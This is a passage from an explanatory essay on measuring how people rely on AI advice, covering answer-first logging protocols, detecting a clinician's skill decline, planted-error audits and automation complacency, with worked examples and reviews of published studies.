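In the third experiment, each of the 86 participants judged some pairs without AI, some with the AI's answer shown immediately, and some by answering first and seeing the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. When it did, they switched answers 43.6 per cent of the time. They accepted 59 per cent of the AI's correct contradictions and 16 per cent of its wrong ones, which suggests that they were fairly good at telling good advice from bad.

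Kokje and colleagues conclude that people followed the AI less after making their own decision. But this compares their response to all advice in one arrangement with their response to advice they had already disagreed with in the other. Anyone who agreed with the AI from the start drops out of the second group. If we count every pair, the percentages in the paper imply the opposite result:

| | AI's answer shown immediately | Answer first, AI shown only on disagreement |
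|---|---|---|
| Final agreement when the AI was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Final agreement when the AI was wrong | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

People who answered first agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, about 26 per cent of their first answers already matched its mistake. In another 12 per cent of cases, they abandoned a correct answer after the AI contradicted it. People who saw the wrong advice immediately agreed with it 28 per cent of the time. That is close to the 26 per cent who made the same mistake without advice, so the advice seems to have misled few of them.

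Kokje and colleagues point out that answering first looks better on pairs the AI got wrong if we exclude those where the person made the same mistake and so saw no advice. But that comparison would be unfair, because it would exclude people's own mistakes from only one side.

The result on wrong advice rests on only nine face pairs. Unlike in an ordinary log, the AI's answer appeared only as an objection, which may have made it more unsettling.

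### Estimating a first answer that nobody gave

The experiments so far compare final answers. To find out whether people give advice more weight when they haven't written down an answer first, researchers also need to know what those people would have answered before seeing the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2026) estimate these missing answers in *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*.

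In a calorie experiment described in 2023, people estimated the calories in dishes from 40 recipes. One group of 196 estimated every dish before and after receiving advice. A second group of 148 was not asked for the first estimate on some dishes, and a third group of 52 was never asked for one. Someone who guesses high on one dish will probably guess high on others, so a statistical model can use the estimates a person gave to predict the missing ones. This works because the researchers chose which estimates to omit, so people couldn't skip the dishes they found hardest.

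People who write down a first estimate often don't change it after seeing advice. Himmelstein and Budescu found that people who weren't asked for their own opinion first didn't anchor on it in this way. They were more willing to consider the advice and gave it more weight. For numerical estimates like these, a forced-prediction log would understate how much people ordinarily defer.

The result was different when people forecast probabilities. Himmelstein (2023), in *Measuring Persuasion Without Measuring a Prior Belief*, used upcoming baseball games and found clear signs of reactivity, but the existing model of how people use advice did not fit the results well. Himmelstein and Budescu (2026) report that leaving out the first answer in a probability forecasting task produced a hidden confirmation bias and made the forecasts less accurate. Presumably, people still had an opinion and favoured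 advice that fitted it. A forced-prediction log of such forecasts might therefore make people's judgment look better than it ordinarily is.

Other research also suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the task. In a 2015 study by Rader, Soll and Larrick, people who gave no first estimate pushed their final answers away from the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu, who discuss the study, suggest that those people trusted their own knowledge more than people do when counting calories. In politics, *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* found that messages appeared more persuasive when people were asked for their opinions both before and after the message than when they were asked only after. No single correction can therefore convert a switch fraction from a log into a rate for ordinary use.

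### Who benefits, and whether the benefit lasts

People differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and found that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more. When the AI was wrong, accuracy in choosing the ingredient rose from 8 to 29 per cent in the high group and from 9 to 26 per cent in the low group, a small difference in benefit. The difference was clearer when people also had to choose the best replacement. The high group improved from 2 to 11 per cent, while the low group's change from 3 to 6 per cent was not statistically significant.

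*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) describes an experiment in which people engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to work out the answer, and otherwise relied on the AI. If Carla does the same, her first answers will be least meaningful on the hardest moles. De Jong also suggests that a novice may benefit from having to reason alone, while an expert who can already evaluate the advice may just find it tedious.

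The effect of writing an answer first may also depend on the stakes. Among the veterinary radiologists, the one-step group recorded 67 per cent of the flagged findings that needed urgent care, and the two-step group recorded 65 per cent. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. The radiologists may have examined the urgent findings carefully under either protocol, which would explain the smaller difference. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their main results, so it needs a separate test.

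A prompt's effect may fade with repetition. De Jong warns of habituation, in which people learn to respond to a repeated prompt without thinking, much as they dismiss familiar computer warnings. The experiments above were too short to test this. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues took 15 minutes on average, and the radiologists read 40 images each, while Carla might see that many moles within a week.

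People who keep a log for a long time could get used to writing first answers and give careless ones more often. Carla would then seem to be losing skill and deferring more, even if she still examined every mole properly after seeing the classifier's result.

### Requiring a first answer on random cases

An analyst can estimate the effect of writing a first answer on the final judgment if the software requires a first answer on only some cases, chosen at random. On the rest, the software shows the photograph and the advice together and records one answer. The analyst then compares the final judgments in the two sets.

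Suppose Carla logs another 400 moles, 200 under each protocol. The classifier is right on 160 of the 200 in each group, and her answer-first results are the same as before.

| | Answer first | Advice shown immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct advice | 148 of 160 | 154 of 160 |
| Agreed with wrong advice | 26 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Total agreement | 174 of 200 (87%) | 186 of 200 (93%) |
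| Right at the end | 162 of 200 (81%) | 162 of 200 (81%) |

Requiring a first answer lowered her agreement with the classifier by six percentage points. Her accuracy didn't change, because she rejected six more pieces of correct advice as well as six more pieces of wrong advice. The hospital should check whether the new errors were missed melanomas or unnecessary biopsies.

The first answers also provide the unaided baseline needed to estimate acceptance from the difference between groups, as in *Beyond AI advice*. Carla initially agreed with the classifier on 62 per cent of the answer-first moles, and because moles were assigned at random, that is a reasonable estimate of her unaided agreement on the other half. With advice, she agreed on 93 per cent of that half, a gain of 31 percentage points out of a possible 38. Her estimated acceptance rate there is therefore 82 per cent, compared with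 a switch fraction of 66 per cent in the answer-first half.

For numerical forecasts, the analyst could use Himmelstein and Budescu's method to estimate Carla's missing first answers from the ones she did give. This would need enough related forecasts to predict the missing answers well.

The analyst has to include every case in both halves. Counting only initial disagreements in the answer-first half would repeat the uneven comparison in the face-matching study, because the other half has no initial judgments and so can't be filtered the same way.

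One doctor's log may be too small for a firm conclusion. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Carla's six-point difference runs from about 0 to 12 points. For wrong advice alone, the difference is 15 points, but the interval runs from about −4 to 34. A department could calculate the difference between each doctor's two sets, then average the differences across several doctors.

This design measures the average effect of requiring an answer, but it can't show which of the 200 one-step moles Carla would have judged differently. It also can't show whether she formed an opinion on those moles and abandoned it, or never formed one. The design doesn't separate the mechanisms either, though a small third set of moles could help with one of them. If Carla knows in advance that she won't get advice on that set, the analyst can compare those answers with her usual first answers to see whether expecting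 help makes her less careful.

A more serious problem is that the habit of answering first may spread to the other cases. If Carla doesn't know which protocol applies until she opens a case, she may start forming an opinion on every mole before looking at the classifier's result. The two sets would then become more alike, and the log would seem to change her judgment less than it does. Habituation would also make the sets more alike, but by making her think less about the answer-first moles rather than more about the others.

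Alternating the protocols by week might reduce this spillover, but the comparison would need many weeks to average out differences in patients and workload. A department could instead randomly assign some doctors never to give a first answer. The difference between their final judgments and those of colleagues who use the log would include the effect of any habit those colleagues had carried over to other cases. But the doctors who never give a first answer may also be more careful than usual if they know someone is recording their decisions.

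## Detecting a decline in judgment over time

A year after her first 200 moles, Carla logs another 200, again with biopsy results for all. The classifier is still right on 80 per cent of moles, but her own answers have changed.

| Before the advice | Moles, first year | Switched, first year | Moles, second year | Switched, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 112 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Carla right, classifier wrong | 28 | 14 | 24 | 16 |
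| Carla wrong, classifier right | 48 | 36 | 64 | 56 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

Her final answers were right on 162 moles (81 per cent) in the first year and 160 (80 per cent) in the second. A hospital that kept only final answers and outcomes would have no reason to investigate.

The decline shows up in her initial judgments. Before seeing the advice, she was right on 140 moles in the first year (112 + 28) and 120 in the second (96 + 24), so her unaided accuracy fell from 70 to 60 per cent. Her final score fell by only two. Switching after seeing the classifier's advice corrected 56 of her mistakes in the second year, up from 36 in the first, which made up for the 20 fewer correct initial judgments. But she also gave up 16 correct answers, two more than in the first year.

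The other change, in the second row of the table, is that Carla kept her correct answer less often when the classifier was wrong. She kept it half the time in the first year (14 of 28) and a third of the time in the second (8 of 24). The classifier made 40 errors each year, and her final answers repeated 26 of them in the first year and 32 in the second.

She tells good advice from bad about as well as she did a year ago, so the log doesn't support calling her gullible. Her d-prime, which measures this ability, is 0.72, compared with 0.67 then. She has become readier to accept any opposing advice, with good reason. She now makes more mistakes, so the classifier is right in 73 per cent of their disagreements instead of 63 per cent. If a supervisor persuaded her to return to last year's level of scepticism, she would probably lose about three more right answers in 200.

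She has become worse at doing the job alone. If the classifier went offline, she would be right on 120 of 200 moles, down from 140. She has also stopped improving on the classifier's accuracy, because she corrects eight of its errors but rejects eight of its correct answers.

Reliance scores alone could miss this. De Jong points out that studies of people using AI over repeated sessions have mostly tracked trust and reliance, which may not reveal changes in independent judgment. For example, Carla's acceptance of correct advice rose from 75 to 88 per cent, which looks like progress.

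The gap between her initial and final accuracy also widened from 11 points to 20, so the classifier's benefit seems to have grown. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a protocol for testing what people retain after using AI to check claims. It recommends reporting accuracy with and without the AI alongside any such gap, because the gap can widen when people do better with the AI or worse without it.

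### Other reasons for agreement to rise

Carla's final answers matched the classifier's on 92 per cent of moles in the second year, up from 87 per cent. A hospital would probably notice this trend first, and it could have several causes.

| Possible cause | Unaided accuracy | AI's accuracy | Further sign in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI improved | Steady | Rises | The change follows a new model version |
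| The cases became easier | Rises | Usually rises | The mix of cases changed |
| The person learned | Rises | Steady | More rows where both are right |
| The person absorbed the AI's errors | Falls on cases the AI gets wrong | Steady | More rows where both are wrong |
| The person lost skill | Falls on most kinds of case | Steady | More initial disagreements |

In Carla's log, the classifier's accuracy didn't change, so a better classifier can't explain the trend. Easier moles or real learning would have raised her unaided accuracy, as Ben's rose when he learned from the classifier's results.

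A more serious possibility is that the moles Carla sees have become harder to judge. If local family doctors began treating the obvious cases themselves and sent her only the doubtful ones, her unaided accuracy would fall without any loss of skill. Harder moles would usually make the classifier less accurate too, so its steady 80 per cent is some evidence against this, though not conclusive, because some moles may be difficult for people and easy for the classifier.

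An analyst can check whether she has absorbed the classifier's errors by comparing her initial judgments on the moles it got right with those on the moles it got wrong. In the first year, she was initially wrong on 30 per cent of each group (48 of the 160 it got right and 12 of the 40 it got wrong). In the second year, she was initially wrong on 40 per cent of each (64 of 160 and 16 of 40). If she had been learning the classifier's mistakes, her error rate should have risen more on the moles it got wrong.

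The reliance scores from a forced-prediction log leave out absorbed errors. Suppose that ten of the classifier's 40 errors in the first year were scalp melanomas that it called benign. Carla's first answer was correct for all ten, but she switched to the classifier's answer on five. A year later, she has come to think that such moles are benign, so she agrees with the classifier from the start. The same ten cases would now be logged as "both wrong", because she has no correct answer to give up. If everything else stayed the same, she would keep 9 of 18 correct answers against wrong advice instead of 14 of 28, which is still 50 per cent, but all ten patients with scalp melanomas would get the wrong answer instead of five.

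### Errors that outlast the AI

People can adopt an AI's errors in this way within a few minutes, at least on a simple task. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose a fictional disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in images of tissue. Some participants saw an AI's recommendation with each of 60 images. The recommendation was right for 50 images and wrong for the other ten, in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark and 60 per cent were light. These errors were easy to see, since people without AI misjudged only about 6 per cent of the same images.

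All 199 participants in this experiment then judged 25 more images without help. On the type of image that the AI had always got wrong, people who had used it made errors 18 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for people who had not. In another experiment, with 197 participants, the figures were 33 and 7 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

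Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may have learned the AI's error, or they may have been slow to start looking carefully again once the recommendations stopped. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the results well, because people made almost no errors on images with the opposite mix of colours, which should have been about as difficult. The AI's influence also spread to images it had never rated. In the first of these experiments, when an image had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and so no correct answer, people who had used the AI chose the answer that matched its error 58 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for people who hadn't used it.

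Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran a newer test with 243 people, some of whom never had AI help. When everyone later worked unaided, the error rates on the type of image the AI had got wrong were:

| Earlier experience | Later unaided errors |
|---|---|
| Used the AI without a warning | 24% |
| Used the AI after a warning that AI can be biased and wrong | 15% |
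| Never used the AI | 6% |

People who used the AI without a warning showed a statistically significant difference from people who never used it, but not from users who were warned. The evidence that errors persist is therefore stronger than the evidence that a warning helps. While the AI was still giving advice, the warning made hardly any difference (32 against 35 per cent).

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* similarly reports that, in a range of other tasks, people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI became more biased themselves. But in both sets of experiments by Vicente and Matute, participants saw the unaided images straight after receiving the AI's advice, and had learned the task only minutes earlier. The results don't show whether errors learned from the AI would last a month, or whether a dermatologist with ten years' experience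 would learn them at all.

### Ruling out the alternatives

Carla judges the same set of test photographs, all with known biopsy results, without advice once now and once in a year. If she does worse the second time, harder patients can't be the reason.

She might remember some of the photographs, though, which could hide a decline. Trattner therefore recommends new items for each test, in matched sets that people take in different orders. Suppose set B is five points harder than set A. Doctors who take A first will seem to lose five points, and doctors who take B first will seem to gain five, so the difference cancels out in the average. Carla can't take the sets in both orders, but her colleagues' scores would show how much harder set B is.

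Test photographs can show that Carla got worse, but not that the classifier caused it. She might be tired of her job or of the test. Comparing her with doctors who do the same work without the classifier would help separate these causes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between people who lost access to an AI and people who never had it.

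The hospital should assign doctors to the groups at random. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solving logic puzzles could choose whether to ask an AI for help. When they later worked alone, those who had asked solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but people who seek help may already differ from those who don't.

A person can fall behind a comparison group without losing skill. If doctors without the classifier improve from 70 to 75 per cent while Carla stays at 70, she has missed a chance to learn but is no worse than before. Trattner proposes one comparison group that practises the task without AI and another that spends the time on something unrelated. In his made-up example, people score 70 per cent after practising with AI, 70 per cent after practising without it and 60 per cent after no extra practice. The AI users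 have learned something, but no more than they would have learned by practising without AI.

Periods without advice can show whether careless first answers explain the fall. The hospital could turn the classifier off for some weeks and tell Carla in advance. If she is right on 70 per cent of moles in those weeks but only 60 per cent of her first answers are right in ordinary weeks, she probably still has the skill but answers carelessly when she expects advice. If she is right on 60 per cent in both, her skill has probably declined.

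An unaided test straight after a session with the classifier may pick up an effect that wears off by the next morning. Trattner suggests waiting a week or two, and longer for tools people use at work, because a test after a week can't show what happens over months.

Turning off a good classifier also puts patients at risk. In the second year, Carla would make 80 mistakes in 200 cases without it, compared with 40 with it. A hospital could avoid this risk by testing her on archived photographs, or by having a colleague check her unaided answers against the classifier before anyone acts on them.

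### How many entries it takes

A log of 200 moles a year is small for detecting a decline in accuracy. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Carla's ten-point fall in unaided accuracy runs from about 1 to 19 points. If a doctor's true accuracy fell from 70 to 60 per cent, comparing two logs of this size would give a statistically significant result only about 55 per cent of the time.

Researchers usually aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, which they call 80 per cent power. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the approximate number of entries needed in each period is

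entries = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies in the two periods.

- To detect a fall from 70 to 60 per cent, Carla needs 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 350 entries per period.
- To detect a fall from 80 to 75 per cent, she needs 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090.

Detecting smaller changes takes far more entries because the formula divides by the square of the difference. At 20 seconds each, 1,090 entries would take Carla about six hours per period. That is feasible for a doctor who examines 2,000 moles a year, but not for someone who makes one important decision a week.

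The formula also assumes that the entries are independent, and repeated entries by one person often aren't. If Carla is exhausted one afternoon, she may misjudge several moles for the same reason, so the second mistake tells us less than the first. A common correction divides the number of entries by

1 + (entries per session − 1) × correlation

where the correlation measures how alike the results from one session are. If she logs ten moles per session and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. Her 350 entries would then be worth only about 184 independent ones, and she would need about 665 to make up for it.

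To learn whether the classifier weakens doctors' judgment in general, a department needs data from more doctors as well as more entries per doctor. A thousand entries from Carla may be good evidence about her own judgment, but they provide little evidence about her colleagues, who may have improved.

Detecting a decline also requires enough different cases. If every doctor judges the same 20 test photographs, one misleading photograph affects all their scores, and adding more doctors won't fix that. Since each person judges many cases and each case is judged by many people, Trattner recommends estimating the sample size by simulation. The analyst generates thousands of simulated logs with realistic differences between people and between cases, then counts how often the planned analysis detects the change.

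### When the AI is rarely wrong

Carla's ability to resist wrong advice is even harder to track, because it can be measured only when her first answer is right and the classifier is wrong. She would need about 130 such cases a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 33 per cent in the share of correct answers she keeps. She had 28 in the first year and 24 in the second, so the apparent fall could easily be due to chance.

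A more accurate classifier makes the shortage worse. If its advice is 95 per cent accurate, 200 entries contain only ten errors, and a doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time will initially be right on about seven of them. If she then switches to the classifier's wrong answer on three of those seven, her rate of over-reliance is 43 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 82 per cent. That interval is too wide to tell whether she rarely or usually gives up a correct answer.

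She would need around 96 such cases to bring the margin of error down to about ten percentage points either way, which would take about 2,700 entries. With a classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time, she would need about 13,700 entries.

### Planting errors on purpose

One remedy is to insert wrong advice on cases whose true answer is known. If the hospital adds 40 archived moles with deliberately wrong advice to the 200 ordinary ones, the doctor's initial judgment will be right on about 28 of them. Added to the seven from the ordinary cases, these give her about 35 chances to resist wrong advice, which makes the confidence interval about half as wide.

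Airports have long done something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get little practice and almost no feedback. The share of planted threats that a screener finds, called the hit rate, also measures their performance. Under European Union rules, many airports send screeners with low hit rates for retraining, and they must pass a test before returning to work.

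The average hit rate at the airport in the study was 88 per cent, but this probably overstates how well screeners would find real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images and, after adjusting for their sampling method, estimated that 34 per cent looked unrealistic. In some, the software had placed a threat where it seemed to pass through another object, or had put a gun on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide one. Among images of loose items in a tray, 65 per cent had a problem of this kind, compared with 8 per cent of images of bags.

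Hit rates are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who find more planted threats also do better in a certification test. A hospital could likewise plant errors to see whether Carla catches fewer of them than she did last year. The comparison would be fair only if the planted errors were equally difficult in both years. Her results would be a poor guide to how many of the classifier's real errors she catches, because a planted "benign" label on an obvious melanoma is much easier to reject than a real error on a mole that would mislead most people.

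Planting many errors also makes the classifier seem less accurate. In the example with 40 planted errors, the doctor sees 50 wrong labels in 240, so a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate appears to be 79 per cent accurate. She should trust it less, and the log will then underestimate how readily she defers to the real one. Experiments can plant an even higher proportion of errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating, an error rate at which a real classifier would be unlikely to stay in use.

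Even a small number of planted cases can change how people search. People tend to miss things that rarely appear. In one artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. Planted targets make the real ones seem less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with students who searched screens of similar shapes for a rare T or O. In one experiment, the researchers gave 81 students extra trials that always contained a target, and made one letter the target in 80 per cent of them. The students' success rate at finding that letter in the ordinary trials rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent. For the other letter, the change from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent was not statistically significant.

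If most of the errors the hospital plants are missed melanomas on the scalp, Carla may become more alert to those and no better at spotting other errors. That would be good for patients with scalp melanomas, but the log would no longer measure how she behaves without planted errors. If the hospital began planting errors in the second year, it might also hide a real decline in her judgment.

More alertness can also bring more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms, which for Carla would mean more needless biopsies. Becker and colleagues found no such increase when they spread the extra trials through the task.

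A hospital that plants errors must also make sure nobody acts on them. Using archived photographs is safer than using those of current patients, and the software should correct each planted error as soon as the doctor gives her final answer. Prompt correction also matters because Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that a doctor who repeatedly sees the same wrong label might learn it. The hospital should tell its doctors that some of the advice is deliberately wrong, even though this will probably make them more careful than usual. Otherwise, they may stop trusting the classifier and the hospital when they find out.

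### A four-week log of judgments about news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, came closest to keeping a forced-prediction log over time. In three sessions, two weeks apart, they asked 67 people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated with AI. In each session, participants judged four items and rated their confidence, discussed each item with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, and judged it again. They then judged four new items without the chatbot.

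The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, but people's unaided accuracy didn't improve over the four weeks:

| Unaided judgments | Change from first session to last |
|---|---|
| Before using the AI | Down 6.8 points (not statistically significant) |
| On new items after using the AI | Down 15.3 points (statistically significant) |

The 6.8-point fall comes from initial judgments, so it corresponds to the fall in Carla's unaided accuracy. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the result is compatible with both a large decline and no decline. The study collected at most 268 answers per session, from 67 people answering four items each. If accuracy began at 70 per cent, the study would have needed about 750 independent answers per session for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6.8-point fall.

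The number of answers the study collected is also unclear. The paper reports 1,512 ratings in each phase, but 67 people judging four items in three sessions would produce 804.

The larger fall, on new items after the conversations, is harder to dismiss as chance, but fatigue could explain some of it because those items came at the end of a 40-minute session. Equal tiredness in every session would lower all three scores equally, so fatigue can explain a decline only if people tired sooner or cared less as the weeks went on. That is plausible for paid online participants in their third session. Rani and colleagues suggest that the decline may partly reflect fatigue or a short-lived dependence on the AI, since people seemed to recover somewhat between sessions.

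Nearly all of the decline came from fabricated items. Accuracy on those fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real news stayed about the same. Accuracy on real news should have fallen too if people had started clicking at random, and risen if they had only become more inclined to call everything real. They may have become worse at spotting fakes, or they might have stopped looking closely and accepted more fakes as real.

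Dropout also limits the findings. Rani and colleagues recruited 105 people, of whom 28 left before the end, and excluded another ten for failing attention checks. Since they analysed only people who completed every session, the decline can't have come from good judges leaving halfway through. But the 38 missing people might have shown a different trend. Trattner recommends reporting results for everyone who started, with explicit assumptions about the missing answers, and recruiting extra people. Researchers who expect to keep 80 per cent of their participants need to recruit 25 per cent more than their target.

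The researchers also made the advice unusually good. They removed six of their 55 news items because the AI had misclassified them, and instructed the chatbot to steer people towards the right answer. People who were initially wrong changed their minds in 81 per cent of conversations, and people who were initially right kept their answer in 99 per cent. These figures can't show whether participants would have resisted wrong advice, because the study was designed not to give them any.

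This also makes one of the study's signs of growing reliance hard to interpret. The researchers measured agreement with the chatbot by counting phrases such as "you're right" in people's messages, and it rose from 20.9 per cent in the first session to 28.5 per cent in the last. But people who had learned that the chatbot was nearly always right had good reason to agree with it more often.

No group in the study went without the AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, so the study can't establish that the chatbot made anyone worse. It does support their conclusion that the conversations built no detectable lasting skill. A comparison group of similar people, judging the same items on the same schedule without the chatbot, would have shown how much of the decline had other causes.

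## Automation complacency: what happens when people stop checking

When Carla is keeping the log, she examines each mole herself because the software hides the classifier's result until she has answered. In her ordinary work, the result is already on the screen, so she can read "benign", record it and call in the next patient without examining the mole. If the classifier is right, as it usually is, nobody will find out that she skipped the examination.

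Psychologists studied this kind of lapse in aviation long before doctors had classifiers. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel tanks, and monitored an automatic system that was supposed to correct abnormal engine readings. When the system failed to correct one, the volunteer had to notice and correct it. For some volunteers, the system corrected a constant share of abnormal readings, either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent. For others, the share alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

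People whose system had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of its failures, compared with 82 per cent for people whose system varied in reliability. When watching the system was their only job, volunteers caught failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other work to do and the system's steady behaviour gave them little reason to check it.

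Even at its best, the system failed to correct one abnormal reading in eight, so the volunteers had far more practice at catching failures than a doctor using a good classifier would get.

### Errors of omission and commission

A person who relies on an alarm can make an error of omission, by failing to act because the alarm stayed silent, or an error of commission, by acting on a false alarm. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* They gave students a simulated flight task, some with only gauges and others with gauges plus an automated aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could make mistakes.

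People using the aid made two kinds of error that they could have avoided by checking the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people without an aid. When it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, they followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

Errors of omission are a particular problem for a forced-prediction log. Suppose Carla's classifier marks suspicious moles and shows nothing for the rest. If the software creates a row only when the classifier marks a mole, an unmarked melanoma that she overlooks won't appear in the log. The log needs a row for every mole, marked or unmarked, or for a random sample of them all.

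*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The same review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so a second doctor looking at the same screen may not be much of a safeguard. It also found that neither training nor instructions prevent this bias. These findings fit the review's explanation that complacency depends mainly on where people direct their attention. Telling Carla to check the classifier carefully doesn't give her more time, and after a few hundred correct results, her patient will again seem to need her attention more than the classifier does.

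### How often an ideal monitor would have looked

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. An operator with three tasks can't watch the gauges all the time, and even one who divided their attention perfectly would be looking elsewhere when some faults appeared. To show that an operator was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would have checked the gauges and show that the real one checked less often. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, quotes their complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals.

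Suppose a hospital lets the classifier clear moles by itself and asks Carla to re-examine some of the cleared ones between appointments. If the best use of her time is to re-examine one in five, she will miss about four-fifths of the classifier's mistakes without being complacent. If she re-examines only one in 50, she is complacent even if she happens to catch the month's only missed melanoma.

The objection applies to the 1993 experiment. The gap between 33 and 82 per cent shows that people with the constant system could have caught more failures, but not that they should have, because looking at the gauges more often might have made them worse at the joystick or fuel-tank tasks.

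One way to measure complacency is to record what people check. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. Confirming a diagnosis required certain readings, so the researchers could compare the readings each person opened with the ones they needed. This method reveals poor checking even when the aid is right, and researchers don't have to guess how often an ideal operator would look at a gauge.

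Participants generally checked the aid's diagnoses less than they needed to. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be the ones who had checked least, though poor checking didn't always lead to an error. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked significantly more than those who had only been told it might, but still not enough. Showing people real failures during training can therefore reduce complacency, even if it doesn't eliminate it.

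Part of the objection still stands, because counting the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis makes a full check the standard every time. If an aid is right 99 times in 100 and a full check takes several minutes, a busy operator might do better to check half the readings, or to check fully only some of the time. The right amount of checking depends on how bad a missed fault would be and what else the operator could do with the time. A record of opened readings also can't show whether the operator understood them.

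### Recruiters who had a better AI

If people check less when a machine seems dependable, a more accurate AI might lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. They had to decide whether to interview each applicant based only on mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested its participants' maths, so each decision had a correct answer.

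The recruiters judged the first four résumés alone and the next eight with their assigned AI, with feedback after each. The main results come from the remaining 32 résumés, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was.

| | Correct decisions | Time per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 seconds |
| AI right about 75% of the time | 75% | 30 seconds |
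| AI right about 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds |
| AI right more than 99% of the time | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters spent much longer on each résumé with the 75 per cent AI than with the 85 per cent AI, and the difference is statistically solid. Dell'Acqua takes this as a sign that people with the better AI had stopped paying attention. But they spent about as long on each résumé as people with no AI, so it is at least as accurate to say that the weaker AI made people work harder. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal part of a résumé was around eight in every group.

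The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. On the yes-or-no decisions, the one-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, the weaker AI's users did better, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* overstates the weaker AI's advantage by presenting it as clear and striking.

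Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the better AI could have been right 85 per cent of the time by following every recommendation. They overrode it often enough to lower their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Unaided recruiters were right only 72 per cent of the time, so closer attention might not have helped, and it might have led to more mistaken overrides. Collins would take the recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

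He also notes that the two AIs came with different descriptions. The better one was described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the other as performing "well" and making "some". This wording might have affected people more than the percentages did. He expects the results on time and effort to hold up better than the result on accuracy.

Dell'Acqua's mathematical model helps explain why working less needn't be a lapse. In the model, a recruiter can accept the AI's answer or study the résumé, which takes effort but always reveals the truth. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to her and the effort costs her 0.2:

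- If the AI is 75 per cent likely to be right, accepting its answer is worth 0.75 and studying is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. She studies, and is always right.
- If the AI is 85 per cent likely to be right, accepting its answer is worth 0.85 and studying is still worth 0.8. She accepts, and is right 85 per cent of the time.

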